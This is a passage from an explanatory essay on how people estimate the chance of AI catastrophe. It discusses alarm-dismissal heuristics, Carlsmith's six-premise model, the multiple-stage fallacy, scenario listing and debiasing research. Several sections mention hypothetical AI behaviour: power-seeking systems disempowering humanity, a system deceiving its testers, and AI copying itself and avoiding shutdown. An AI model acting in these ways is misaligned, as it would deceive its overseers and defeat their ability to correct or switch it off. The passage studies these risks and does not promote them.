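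All these numbers may be less reliable than they look. Members of the public first gave a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which lies between the estimates of the two groups in the tournament. When the researchers showed them a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities, the median estimate fell to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop. The researchers then removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Experts and superforecasters would probably change their estimates less, but as of 2024 nobody had tried the experiment on them.

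Newer estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts in May and June 2026 on the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. Their median forecast was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

### Right 999 times out of 1,000

In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a security guard at a pillow shop who learns to ignore every noise because it has always been the wind. The guard is almost never wrong, but a rock with "no robbers" painted on it would do the same job. Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the essay in *Rock is Strong*. One weakness of the story is that it treats detecting robbers as the guard's only purpose, when the sight of him may keep them away. A forecaster who dismisses every warning doesn't have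 that excuse, because she provides only the forecast.

Suppose one alarm in 1,000 is true. Someone who dismisses them all is right 99.9% of the time and never detects anything. The Brier score hardly penalises this. If a share p of the alarms is true, the mean squared errors are

Always forecasting 0%: p

Always forecasting p: p(1 − p)

The difference is p², which is one millionth when p is 0.1%. But a logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so a single true alarm gives the 0% forecaster a score of minus infinity.

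The difference between a 0.1% chance and a 0% chance matters much more for decisions. If ignoring a true alarm would cost $10 million, a 0.1% chance that an alarm is true means an expected loss of $10,000 from ignoring it. A $1,000 check is then worth making if it would prevent more than a tenth of that loss. At 0%, the expected loss is zero, so no check is worth paying for.

Organisations can end up rewarding people who never check whether an alarm is real. If one alarm in 1,000 is real, an investigator who catches 80% of real alarms and wrongly accepts 1% of false ones will make about ten mistakes per 1,000 alarms, nearly all of them from accepting false alarms. A colleague who dismisses every alarm will make one, so a manager who counts mistakes will promote the colleague. Alexander worries that a whole profession can fill up with people who dismiss every alarm, and that the public then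 takes their agreement as extra evidence of safety, even though ten experts who all apply the same rule provide no more evidence than the rule itself.

Even an excellent argument can't reduce the probability of AI catastrophe to zero, because the argument might be wrong. Suppose a person is 99.9% sure of a proof that AI catastrophe is impossible, and would put the chance at 10% if the proof failed. Her overall estimate should be 0.01%. A commenter on the silliness essay points out that a person would need at least three or four independent arguments of that quality to show that a risk is below one in seven billion. The usual reasons for dismissing AI catastrophe are weaker than that and less independent.

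### When alarming claims cost nothing

Someone who takes every small chance of a vast loss seriously is easy to exploit. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and says that otherwise he will use secret powers to kill a trillion people. If there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000 lives. If his target thinks the chance is lower, he can threaten to kill more people.

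Real warnings can work similarly even when everyone is sincere. A charity that describes a bigger disaster may get more donations. An AI company may attract investors by calling its product powerful enough to be dangerous, though other companies gain by calling theirs harmless. If the public gave its attention to the largest imaginable loss, it would soon hear about little else.

The best defence is to ask for evidence that would be hard to produce if the claim were false. The mugger could name any number of victims whether or not he had secret powers, so the number is no evidence that he has them. An outside group's investigation of a break-in is different, because nobody can produce the logs of hundreds of misbehaving agents just by talking. The case for taking AI catastrophe seriously also doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 1 in 260,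 and few people would drive over a bridge with that chance of collapsing under them.

### Choosing what to examine

A busy person needs some rule for choosing what to examine, and Krueger's eight are reasonable candidates. A screening rule can be wrong often and still be useful if people reconsider rejected claims when better evidence appears. These rules do much more damage when people use them to settle the question, because people then also dismiss the evidence that would show the rule was wrong.

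Screening in stages saves most of the time without giving up on true alarms. Suppose someone has 1,000 warnings to consider:

1. Spend ten minutes on each and keep the 50 that look most serious.
2. Spend a day on each of those and keep two.
3. Spend a month on each of the two.

This staged review takes about 890 hours, or five and a half working months. Spending a month on every warning would take more than 80 years. If a true alarm has an 80% chance of passing each of the first two stages, it has a 64% chance of reaching the last stage, compared with zero under the rule "always dismiss".

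Krueger made a similar distinction. He thought researchers should not refuse to hear a well-made case from someone they respect, but he was unsure whether they had any obligation to look into the subject if they had only seen a few headlines about Elon Musk. By 2026 researchers have seen much more than that, and the case clearly deserves examination in the second stage.

Once a person has studied the arguments, she should no longer need most of the rules. She can judge the reasons directly, so it no longer matters who first raised the alarm or how strange it sounded. The poor record of clever theories is still relevant, because even a careful reader can miss a flaw. She therefore has reason to be less sure of a high estimate, and equally of a very low one.

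Someone who sets the question aside can also write down what would make them reconsider it. The sceptics in the 2023 study, for example, said their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator such as METR found by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They put the chance of such a finding at 1%.

Someone who gives a low estimate can still think the risk deserves attention. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce threats to humanity's survival. The superforecasters and the experts both gave the largest share to AI.

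## Does splitting a risk into steps or scenarios improve the estimate?

It is hard to estimate the likelihood of AI catastrophe with a single number, so most careful attempts split the question up. Some break one route to catastrophe into steps and multiply the chances of the steps. Others list several routes and add up their chances. Multiplying should prevent the well-known error of judging a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts.

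### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate two things together as more likely than one of them alone, as most students did with Linda the feminist bank teller. The rule they break is

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

because every case of A and B together is also a case of B.

Professional forecasters can also judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for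 both events, so adding a cause more than tripled the typical estimate.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people were influenced by how well the cause would explain the effect. An invasion would be an excellent reason to break off relations, even though it was unlikely. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a man was more likely to be both over 55 and a heart attack victim than to have had a heart attack. When the statement about age referred to a second, unrelated man, the error rate halved to 29%.

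Gigerenzer objects that people may read "probable" as "plausible". This objection is weaker against the Istanbul result, because those forecasters chose percentages. Each forecaster also saw only one version, so they had no reason to read "a breakdown" as "a breakdown without an invasion". Tversky and Kahneman checked for a similar misreading among physicians, who ranked a pair of symptoms as more likely than the less typical symptom alone 91% of the time. Of the 62 physicians they asked, 60 had understood that a patient with one symptom might have others too.

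Gigerenzer's other point, that people do better with frequencies, fits Tversky and Kahneman's own results. When they asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% wrongly gave the second a higher figure. When the question was how many men out of 100, 25% made this error. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are usually percentages for a one-off event, the format in which people make more of these errors.

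The Istanbul answers were inconsistent, but that doesn't show which one was wrong. Forecasters who considered only the diplomatic breakdown may not have thought of an invasion. If so, their estimate of 0.14% was too low, and mentioning the invasion reminded the other group of an important possibility.

### What multiplying fixes

A forecaster can avoid the fallacy by using the rule

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens)

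If she gives the invasion a 1% chance, and a breakdown a 20% chance if the invasion happens, the chance of both is 0.2%. She can then add the chance of a breakdown without an invasion, perhaps 0.1%, to get 0.3% for a breakdown of any kind. Because this total includes the 0.2%, the detailed story can no longer come out more likely than the simple one.

Multiplying also corrects a more general error. Yudkowsky notes that people overestimate the chance that every event on a list will happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one will. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, the chance that all seven happen is only 48%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 52%.

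He warned that detailed reassurances can therefore make people feel too safe. Suppose someone says that AI will be safe because of five things, each 90% likely. If safety requires all five, the chance of safety is 59%. If any one of them is enough, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000, as long as they fail independently. But a single weakness, such as a system that can deceive everyone who tests it, might defeat all five. A forecaster has to know whether safety requires every item on her list or just one before she multiplies the probabilities.

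### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he split the risk that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070 into six premises and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column of the table raises each of his estimates by ten percentage points, capped at 100%.

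| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI that beats the best humans at some powerful tasks, makes plans and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% |
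| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5.1% | 12.7% |

Carlsmith used "existential catastrophe" to mean roughly an event that destroys most of what humanity could achieve in the long run. Such an event need not kill everyone, so his figure isn't directly comparable with estimates of extinction risk.

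Hardly anyone could justify choosing 65% over 75% on questions like these, yet raising every estimate by ten points multiplies the final probability by about two and a half. Lowering every estimate by ten points reduces it to 1.6%. Carlsmith knew the result was unstable. His low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Adding about seven points to his estimate for each premise would have been enough to reach that level.

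Splitting the estimate into premises lets readers revise each one as AI changes. By late 2026 the first two premises look much more likely than they did in 2021, since companies now sell AI agents that plan and act on their own. Setting both to 100% raises the product to 9.9%. But the third premise should change too, because Carlsmith gave it only 40% partly because researchers might have 50 years to make progress on the problem. They will have much less time if such systems arrive decades early. The fourth might fall if companies learn from early incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in.

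### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that estimates like Carlsmith's tend to be too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes his main example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was at most 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages, and Silver's method gave him a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets gave him 75%, and he went on to win the nomination.

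The 50% for the last two stages was supposed to apply to a candidate who had already passed four, but such a candidate is probably strong. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, who passes each stage 90% of the time, or a weak one, who passes each stage 10% of the time. His chance of passing any particular stage is then 50%. Multiplying 50% six times gives 1.6%, but his chance of passing all six stages is 27%. If he passes the first four, his chance of passing the last two is 81%.

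As Arbital accepts, a low forecast in August 2015 could still have been reasonable. If there was only a 5% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, the same calculation gives him less than a 3% chance of the nomination at the start, but 81% once he has passed four stages. Splitting the forecast into equal steps hid how much the early results would show about whether he was a strong candidate.

*the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why people fail to multiply the chances of independent events. This is plausible because stages in everyday life are rarely independent. For example, a student who passes three hard exams will probably pass the fourth.

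Two other errors make the product too low. First, people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, and this matters more as the list gets longer. If ten steps each have a 99% chance, the chance of all ten is about 90%, but a cautious forecaster who says 90% for each step gets about 35%. Second, forecasters leave out routes that skip a step. Carlsmith acknowledged that his six premises gave only a lower bound, since people might, for example, build dangerous systems out of curiosity even without strong incentives. He thought this might justify adding a percentage point or two.

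Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method, which he called "a doomed methodology". He had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and knew of only one realistic route to success. He agreed that it is hard to imagine fully what one would believe after several surprising steps, and saw this as a reason to trust the results less. But he pointed out that businesses often estimate how many people will buy something by multiplying the shares of people who pass each stage, and said this works much better than guessing the total.

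Kaufman's example supports splitting an estimate into steps when each step has a record. A shop can count how many visitors put something in their basket and how many of those pay, but there is no record of how often humanity loses control of AI after a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith had a better argument for splitting anyway, which was that a single overall guess may depend on the same steps without anyone examining them. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, and the faults of splitting don't show that a single guess is better.

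Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. That suggests the number of premises didn't determine his answer, but the check is weak because he already knew the longer version's result and was used to thinking in its terms.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review Carlsmith's report, and twelve of them gave overall estimates. The median was about 3%. The lowest was about 1 in 5 million, from the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest was at least 77%, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters about the premises, and they gave an overall chance of 1%.

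The premises show where some of these people disagreed. The table separately multiplies the probabilities of the first three premises, which are mostly about what people will build, and those of the last three, which are mostly about what happens afterwards.

| Forecaster | First three premises | Last three premises | Product of all six | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 21% | 25% | 5.1% | 5% |
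| Daniel Kokotajlo | 52% | 84% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 44% | 68% | 30% | 30% |
| Superforecasters (group figures) | 42% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1% |
| David Thorstad | 0.015% | 0.15% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters thought the first three premises together were twice as likely as Carlsmith did, but the last three about 50 times less likely. They were more pessimistic than he was about avoiding dangerous systems, and far more optimistic about people containing the damage. Someone who saw only their 1% and his 5% would probably have guessed that they expected less capable AI. The split is useful here because it shows where they disagreed, even if nobody trusts the product of the estimates.

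Multiplying the superforecasters' group figures also gives only a fifth of their overall estimate. Typical answers to separate questions don't have to multiply to a typical total, because a person who gives a typical answer to one question may give an unusual answer to another. Anyone who multiplies survey results should check whether the participants also gave an overall figure.

Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 21 percentage points higher than the product of the probabilities he gave his premises. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and the gap makes sense only if there are other routes to catastrophe or the product is misleading.

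Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million is so low mostly because he gave 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth. He might be right about both, but an estimate that low allows almost no chance that he split the problem incorrectly.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praised the report's reasoning but called its 5% risk estimate "much too low". *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts the two approaches. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires six things to be true, while in Soares's, any one of several conditions could cause it, and survival has the long list of requirements.

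Pessimists can also commit the multiple-stage fallacy when they split survival into separate requirements. Suppose survival requires five things, such as careful companies, competent governments and reliable tests, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance. If she treats them as independent, she gets a 33% chance of survival. But a world with careful companies is also more likely to have reliable tests. If the first requirement has an 80% chance, and each later one has a 95% chance given that the earlier ones are met, the chance of survival is 65%.

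### Why a list of scenarios can add up to too much

Listing scenarios avoids the problem of missing routes, but it has its own bias. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained it in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a description, which means that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A description has more support, written s, the more evidence for it a person can bring to mind:

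Judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking an event means replacing a general description with a list of particular ways it could happen. If A1 and A2 are the only ways that A can happen, and they can't both happen, then

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

A list of specific scenarios can have more support than a general description of the risk, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes others easier to imagine.

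Suppose a person's support is 1 for "an AI catastrophe by 2100" and 19 for "no AI catastrophe by 2100". She then judges the probability of catastrophe to be 1/20, or 5%. The next table shows how her estimate changes if someone describes the catastrophe as a takeover, an engineered pandemic or a war that AI starts, and this raises its support to 3. It also shows the change if someone describes ways things could go well, such as slower progress, better control and timely laws, and this doubles the support for no catastrophe.

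| What the person reads in detail | Calculation | Judged chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 / (1 + 19) | 5% |
| Ways to reach catastrophe | 3 / (3 + 19) | 14% |
| Ways to avoid it | 1 / (1 + 38) | 2.6% |
| Both | 3 / (3 + 38) | 7.3% |

An honest author who writes only about disasters can therefore raise readers' estimates without giving them any new facts, and one who writes only about solutions can lower them. Listing scenarios can make a good estimate worse, but it can also correct an oversight. In the car experiment described earlier, students and mechanics gave too little weight to faults that the diagram left out, so a fuller list would have improved their answers.

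Yudkowsky gives the example of business students about to fly to Thailand, who were asked in separate groups how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, they were willing to pay $17.19 to cover the flight home, $13.90 to cover both flights and $7.44 to cover the whole trip, so the price was highest for the narrowest coverage.

The theory predicts that probabilities for two complementary outcomes will add up to 100%, and that probabilities for three or more can add up to more. This is probably too simple, because Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found pairs of estimates that added up to more than 100% and others that added up to less. People who know very little about either outcome may give both a low probability. Long lists of outcomes can therefore make estimates too high, but no fixed correction will suit everyone.

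### Scenario exercises and open-minded experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenarios on political experts as part of a study that ran for almost 20 years, which he published in 2005. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field. The review *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* describes one exercise, from around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, in which experts judged whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the simple outcomes added up to 100%. They then considered many detailed futures, which combined election results, the referendum, the economy and hostility between the two sides. Their probabilities for those futures added up to 158% on average.

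Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes usually made better forecasts, but the exercise affected them most, and their probabilities added up to 209% on average. Their willingness to imagine how something might happen, which normally helped them, seems to have led them to take too many scenarios seriously.

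Telling people to make the numbers add up to 100% didn't solve the problem. Suppose a fox first gave Canada a 20% chance of breaking up. After the exercise, her scenarios for a break-up add up to 110% and her scenarios for staying together add up to 99%. Dividing everything by 2.09 brings the total to 100% but leaves a 53% chance of a break-up. Rescaling would restore her first estimate only if the exercise had raised both probabilities in the same proportion.

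In a chapter-by-chapter review of the book *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that scenarios of change raised estimates more than scenarios in which things stayed the same. When hedgehogs saw that their estimates added up to an impossible total, they tended to return to their original numbers, while foxes shifted their estimates towards the scenarios. The foxes' accuracy then fell to about the hedgehogs' level. LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited, and the exercises were about politics. But detailed accounts of AI catastrophe also describe dramatic change, so open-minded readers have some reason to be careful with them. Readers can still use them to discover dangers and prepare for them.

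### How to limit both errors

No experiment has shown that a particular way of splitting makes estimates of AI catastrophe more accurate, since nobody can score them. A forecaster can still avoid the errors that other subjects have revealed:

1. Define the outcome and the date, then write down a direct estimate before splitting anything.
2. Divide the main route into a few steps, and estimate each one as if news of the earlier steps had just arrived.
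3. Give a separate number to catastrophe by any other route.
4. Describe the ways to avoid catastrophe in as much detail as the ways to reach it.
5. Count futures out of 1,000 instead of using only percentages.
6. Compare the total with the direct estimate and look for the reason if they differ.

A direct estimate helps only if the forecaster returns to it. Tetlock's foxes had made one before the scenario exercise, and they still moved towards the scenarios. As a different precaution, Kaufman decided before building his cryonics model how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up. This made it harder to adjust the steps until they justified what he already wanted to do.

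The probability assigned to other routes also needs checking. Kaufman's first model of cryonics had so many "other" categories that together they implied a 75% chance of failure for reasons he hadn't named. When the residual category is that large, the named steps have little effect on the estimate.

The advice to count futures has the best experimental support. In Tversky and Kahneman's heart-attack problem, the error rate fell from 65% to 31% when students first estimated the share of men over 55, and to 11% when the questions also asked about 100 men instead of percentages. These results show only that the answers became more consistent. Someone who correctly counts 1,000 imagined futures can still get a bad estimate if those futures are unrealistic.

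Suppose a forecaster's direct estimate of AI catastrophe by 2070 is 15%. She then imagines 1,000 futures. In 700 of them, companies build AI systems that could take power if they tried. In 210 of those, some systems do try, causing serious damage, and in 42 of those, people fail to stop them. She adds the 20 futures in which catastrophe happens some other way, which makes 62 in all, or 6.2%.

She can investigate why her two estimates, 15% and 6.2%, differ. Her direct estimate may have included disasters that fall short of a catastrophe. Or her estimate that people would fail in only 42 of the 210 futures may be too low because she forgot that companies in those futures have already ignored many warnings. If she doubles the 42 to 84, the total rises to 10.4%. If she finds no good reason to prefer either original number, "somewhere between 6% and 15%" describes her view better than a single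 figure would.

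## Which attempts to correct bias can backfire?

Debiasing is a deliberate attempt to reduce bias in a judgment through training, a warning, a procedure or an adjustment. For example, someone might write down a first estimate before splitting a question into parts, or count possible futures instead of giving a percentage. Debiasing may leave people no more accurate than before, or it may backfire and make them less accurate than they would have been without it. To tell which has happened, researchers need a comparison group that gets no help and a standard for which answers are better.

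In the drawbridge experiment, Yudkowsky reports, 57% of people who knew about the flood called the city negligent. In another group who knew about the flood and were also explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, 56% did, so the instruction made almost no difference. At most 24% of people who knew only what the city had known would have called it negligent. The instruction would therefore have backfired if it had raised the share from 57% to, for example, 70%, further from that 24%.

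### The famous backfire effect

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservative Americans became more likely to believe that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after they read a correction. Many people concluded from this "backfire effect" that facts only harden false beliefs. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants, and none backfired.

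Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues (2007), in *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight*, argued that a correction can also backfire by repeating the false claim, because people tend to believe what feels familiar. Later experiments have mostly not found this effect either. It is therefore usually safe to correct a factual error about AI, such as the belief that AI systems can't write working software. The evidence for other kinds of backfire is stronger, though sometimes still limited.

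### Asking for ten reasons

A widely recommended remedy for overconfidence and hindsight bias is to "consider the opposite", or ask yourself why your judgment might be wrong. Thinking of more reasons ought to work better than thinking of fewer.

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, tested this with 79 students, who read about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The researchers told some students that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then asked some of them to list two ways the other side could have won, and some to list ten. Every student who had been told a result estimated what chance they would have given the winner if they hadn't known the result. A control group was told no result and estimated one side's chances.

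| What the students did | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Heard no result | 48% |
| Heard the result and listed nothing | 58% |
| Heard the result and had to list two alternatives | 54% |
| Heard the result and had to list ten alternatives | 68% |

Knowing the result added 10 points, and having to list ten alternatives raised this to 20, so the correction backfired in the strict sense. The students who listed two alternatives did not differ significantly from either of the first two groups, so the experiment doesn't show that listing two helped.

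Students found ten alternatives much harder to produce than two, and they seem to have inferred from the difficulty that few alternatives existed. This is the availability heuristic again, applied to a person's own arguments. The harder students found the task, the higher they put the winner's chances, with a correlation of 0.78.

Other experiments fit this explanation. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, thinking of alternatives also backfired when people contracted their brow muscles while doing it, presumably because frowning feels like effort. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed ways that a football game or the 2000 presidential election could have ended differently. Listing twelve backfired, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. Schwarz and colleagues also describe a study in which some participants wrote arguments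 and others only read them. Unlike the writers, the readers found long lists more persuasive than short ones, so the extra arguments can't have been worthless.

The main experiment had only about 20 students per group, and much of the supporting work comes from the same few researchers. *Nature* reported in 2012 that Sanna had resigned from his university after another researcher questioned data in some of his later papers. That doesn't show anything was wrong with the hindsight studies, but a large independent replication would be much stronger evidence.

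It is a conjecture that this kind of backfire happens in judgments about AI. Suppose a forecaster expects transformative AI by 2030, and a colleague asks her for ten reasons why it might take longer. She writes down four quickly, struggles over the fifth, and takes the difficulty as a sign that her forecast is sound. A sceptic who has to list ten routes to catastrophe could become more sceptical in the same way. If five people each supply two reasons and then read the whole list, they get ten reasons without anyone struggling.

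The forecaster's difficulty in listing ten reasons against her view may also be real evidence, since good reasons are hard to find when there are few of them. She can check by trying to list ten reasons for her view. If she gets stuck on the fifth there too, the task is hard because ten is a lot, and her difficulty isn't evidence about AI.

### Correcting by the wrong amount

People can't observe their own biases directly. According to the psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty, people correct for a bias based on their theory of which way it has moved their judgment and how far. If that theory is wrong, the correction will be wrong too.

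In a 1998 experiment, Richard Petty, Duane Wegener and Paul White had students read arguments for a proposal from a likeable or a dislikeable source. The source did not affect students who thought hard about the arguments. But when the researchers asked other students who thought just as hard not to let the source influence them, those students favoured the proposal more if it came from the dislikeable source. They had corrected for an influence that wasn't there, which created a bias.

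A correction can also go in the right direction and still be too large. If estimates are too high by b on average and someone lowers them all by c, then

Remaining bias = b − c

A correction reduces the size of a bias only if the correction is less than twice as large as the bias. For example, Davies and Roy-Stang suggest doubling a quick estimate of how long a project will take. In a study that Yudkowsky describes, students took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 days longer than they had expected. Doubling their estimate of 33 days would have given 66, which is 11 days too long but half the original error. Doubling would make estimates worse for a team whose projects usually run over by only 20%. If the team expects a project to take 100 days, it will take about 120, and doubling the estimate increases the error from 20 days to 80.

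Readers who discount AI companies' claims as hype can end up further from the truth. If a company says its new system makes programmers 100% faster and the true figure is 80%, a reader who believes the company is off by 20 percentage points, while one who halves every company's figures is off by 30. Readers will also correct the same claim in opposite directions, lowering it if they think companies exaggerate and raising it if they think companies hide their best systems.

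I know of no study that measures how much readers discount such claims, so this is also a conjecture. The evidence about forecasters is better, but it comes from a single case. Cotra's shading of algorithmic progress lowered an estimate that was already too low.

A forecaster with a record of a company's past claims can measure b, the amount the company exaggerates, instead of guessing it. Comparing ten old announcements with later test results would give a rough estimate, and might show that the company exaggerates about some abilities and not others.

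### Warnings that lower belief in everything

Davies and Roy-Stang recommend warning people when information may be misleading, for instance because an AI system wrote it. They cite evidence that warnings reduce the effects of misinformation. But a warning can also make people doubt true information.

In 2020 Katherine Clayton and colleagues published an experiment in which Americans judged true and false headlines. A general warning about misleading articles slightly reduced belief in the false headlines but also reduced belief in the true ones. Labels on particular headlines were more effective. Without a label, 29% of people believed a false headline, compared with 19% when it was labeled "Disputed" and 16% when it was labeled "Rated false".

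Training can have a similar result. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of online games that teach players to recognise misinformation. Players became more willing to call any headline false, but no better at telling false headlines from true ones.

Whether general doubt makes people less accurate depends on how many of the claims they read are true. Suppose a reader believes 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and a warning lowers both figures by 15 points, to 65% and 25%.

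| Share of claims that are true | Judged correctly without the warning | Judged correctly with it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 66% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 62% | 74% |

The same warning backfires in the top row, has no effect in the middle row and helps in the bottom row. Someone who gets AI news from anonymous posts may be closer to the bottom row, and someone who reads investigations by groups such as METR is probably closer to the top. If both hear that most talk about AI is hype or scaremongering, the reader of investigations could start to doubt accurate reports of incidents. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI news, but a specific label, such as "this figure comes from the company's own test", seems safer than a general warning.

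### Finding biases in other people

The best-known evidence that knowledge can make people more stubborn comes from research on political arguments. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge had students read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The final version of their study appeared in 2006, and Yudkowsky describes the results from an earlier version. Students put more effort into attacking arguments they disliked, preferred to read sources on their own side, and held more extreme views after reading a balanced set of arguments. These tendencies were stronger in students who knew a lot about politics, because they had more material for counterarguments.

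Not all later research supports the finding about extreme views. In 2020 Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported three large experiments, one on gun control, in which people tended to move towards the evidence they read even when they disagreed with it. The Taber and Lodge study also doesn't show a backfire in the strict sense, because nobody can score an opinion on gun control for accuracy.

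Yudkowsky extended the result to psychology itself. He told his readers that by teaching them another bias to accuse people of, he might have harmed them and made them slower to react to evidence. This is an inference, because the students in the study knew about politics, not about biases, but it is plausible. Suppose, for example, that a woman starts with even odds on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. She reads five arguments that it will and five that it won't, each strong enough to double or halve the odds. She expects a catastrophe, so she accepts all five arguments for it.

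| How she treats the arguments | Accepted for | Accepted against | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses one unwelcome argument | 5 | 4 | 67% |
| Learns a list of biases and dismisses four unwelcome arguments | 5 | 1 | 94% |
| Applies the list equally and dismisses four on each side | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The list of biases is the same in the last two rows. Applying it to only one side's arguments moves her from 67% to 94%, although all ten arguments together support 50%. A sceptic who did the same would end up at 6%.

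People on both sides of the debate about AI risk can easily accuse each other of bias, but these accusations provide no information about AI. Someone who is worried about AI can attribute a sceptic's calm to normalcy bias, the tendency to expect that life will go on as usual. The sceptic can attribute the worry to films.

Yudkowsky ended his chapter by cautioning that any true idea a person finds uncomfortable will seem to fit at least one known error. He advised looking for mistakes about the facts first: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" An astronomer can't calculate the chance of an asteroid strike by studying the personality of someone who fears one. He still thought it better to know about biases, provided that people watch for them more closely in themselves than in their opponents.

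His own chapter doesn't fully follow this advice. Near the end, he lists about ten biases that might explain why so few people act on threats to humanity's survival, and all of them are reasons people worry too little. A reader could easily list biases that might make people worry too much, and neither list would help estimate the size of the risk.

### What has made people more accurate

From 2011 to 2015, the research agency of the American intelligence services held forecasting tournaments on world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers, whom it randomly assigned to a training course or no training. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that the course took less than an hour and consistently improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

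*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) provides unusually good evidence for a debiasing course, because the researchers scored forecasts of real events over four years. As well as warning people about errors such as overconfidence, the course taught them to look at several reference classes before the details of a case and to average estimates from different sources. It also showed them where to find other people's forecasts. In all four years, forecasters who worked in teams did better than those who worked alone.

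The course may have worked mostly by reducing noise, meaning random scatter in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) distinguish noise from bias with an example in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. The table adds each forecaster's expected Brier score.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
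|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the tosses | always 25% | 0.19 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss, but thinks the coin favours heads by 60 to 40 | 0% or 60% | 0.13 |
| Sees an unrelated toss and thinks it is the first | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |

The third forecaster is biased and scores only slightly worse than the second. The fourth has no bias, because her forecasts average 25%, but she does worse than someone who knows nothing. When Satopää and colleagues applied their model to the tournaments, they found that training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters all helped mainly by reducing noise. While the work was still in progress, Satopää said that only teamwork seemed to have reduced bias, according to the blog Commoncog. People can therefore benefit from "debiasing" training that leaves much of their bias in place.

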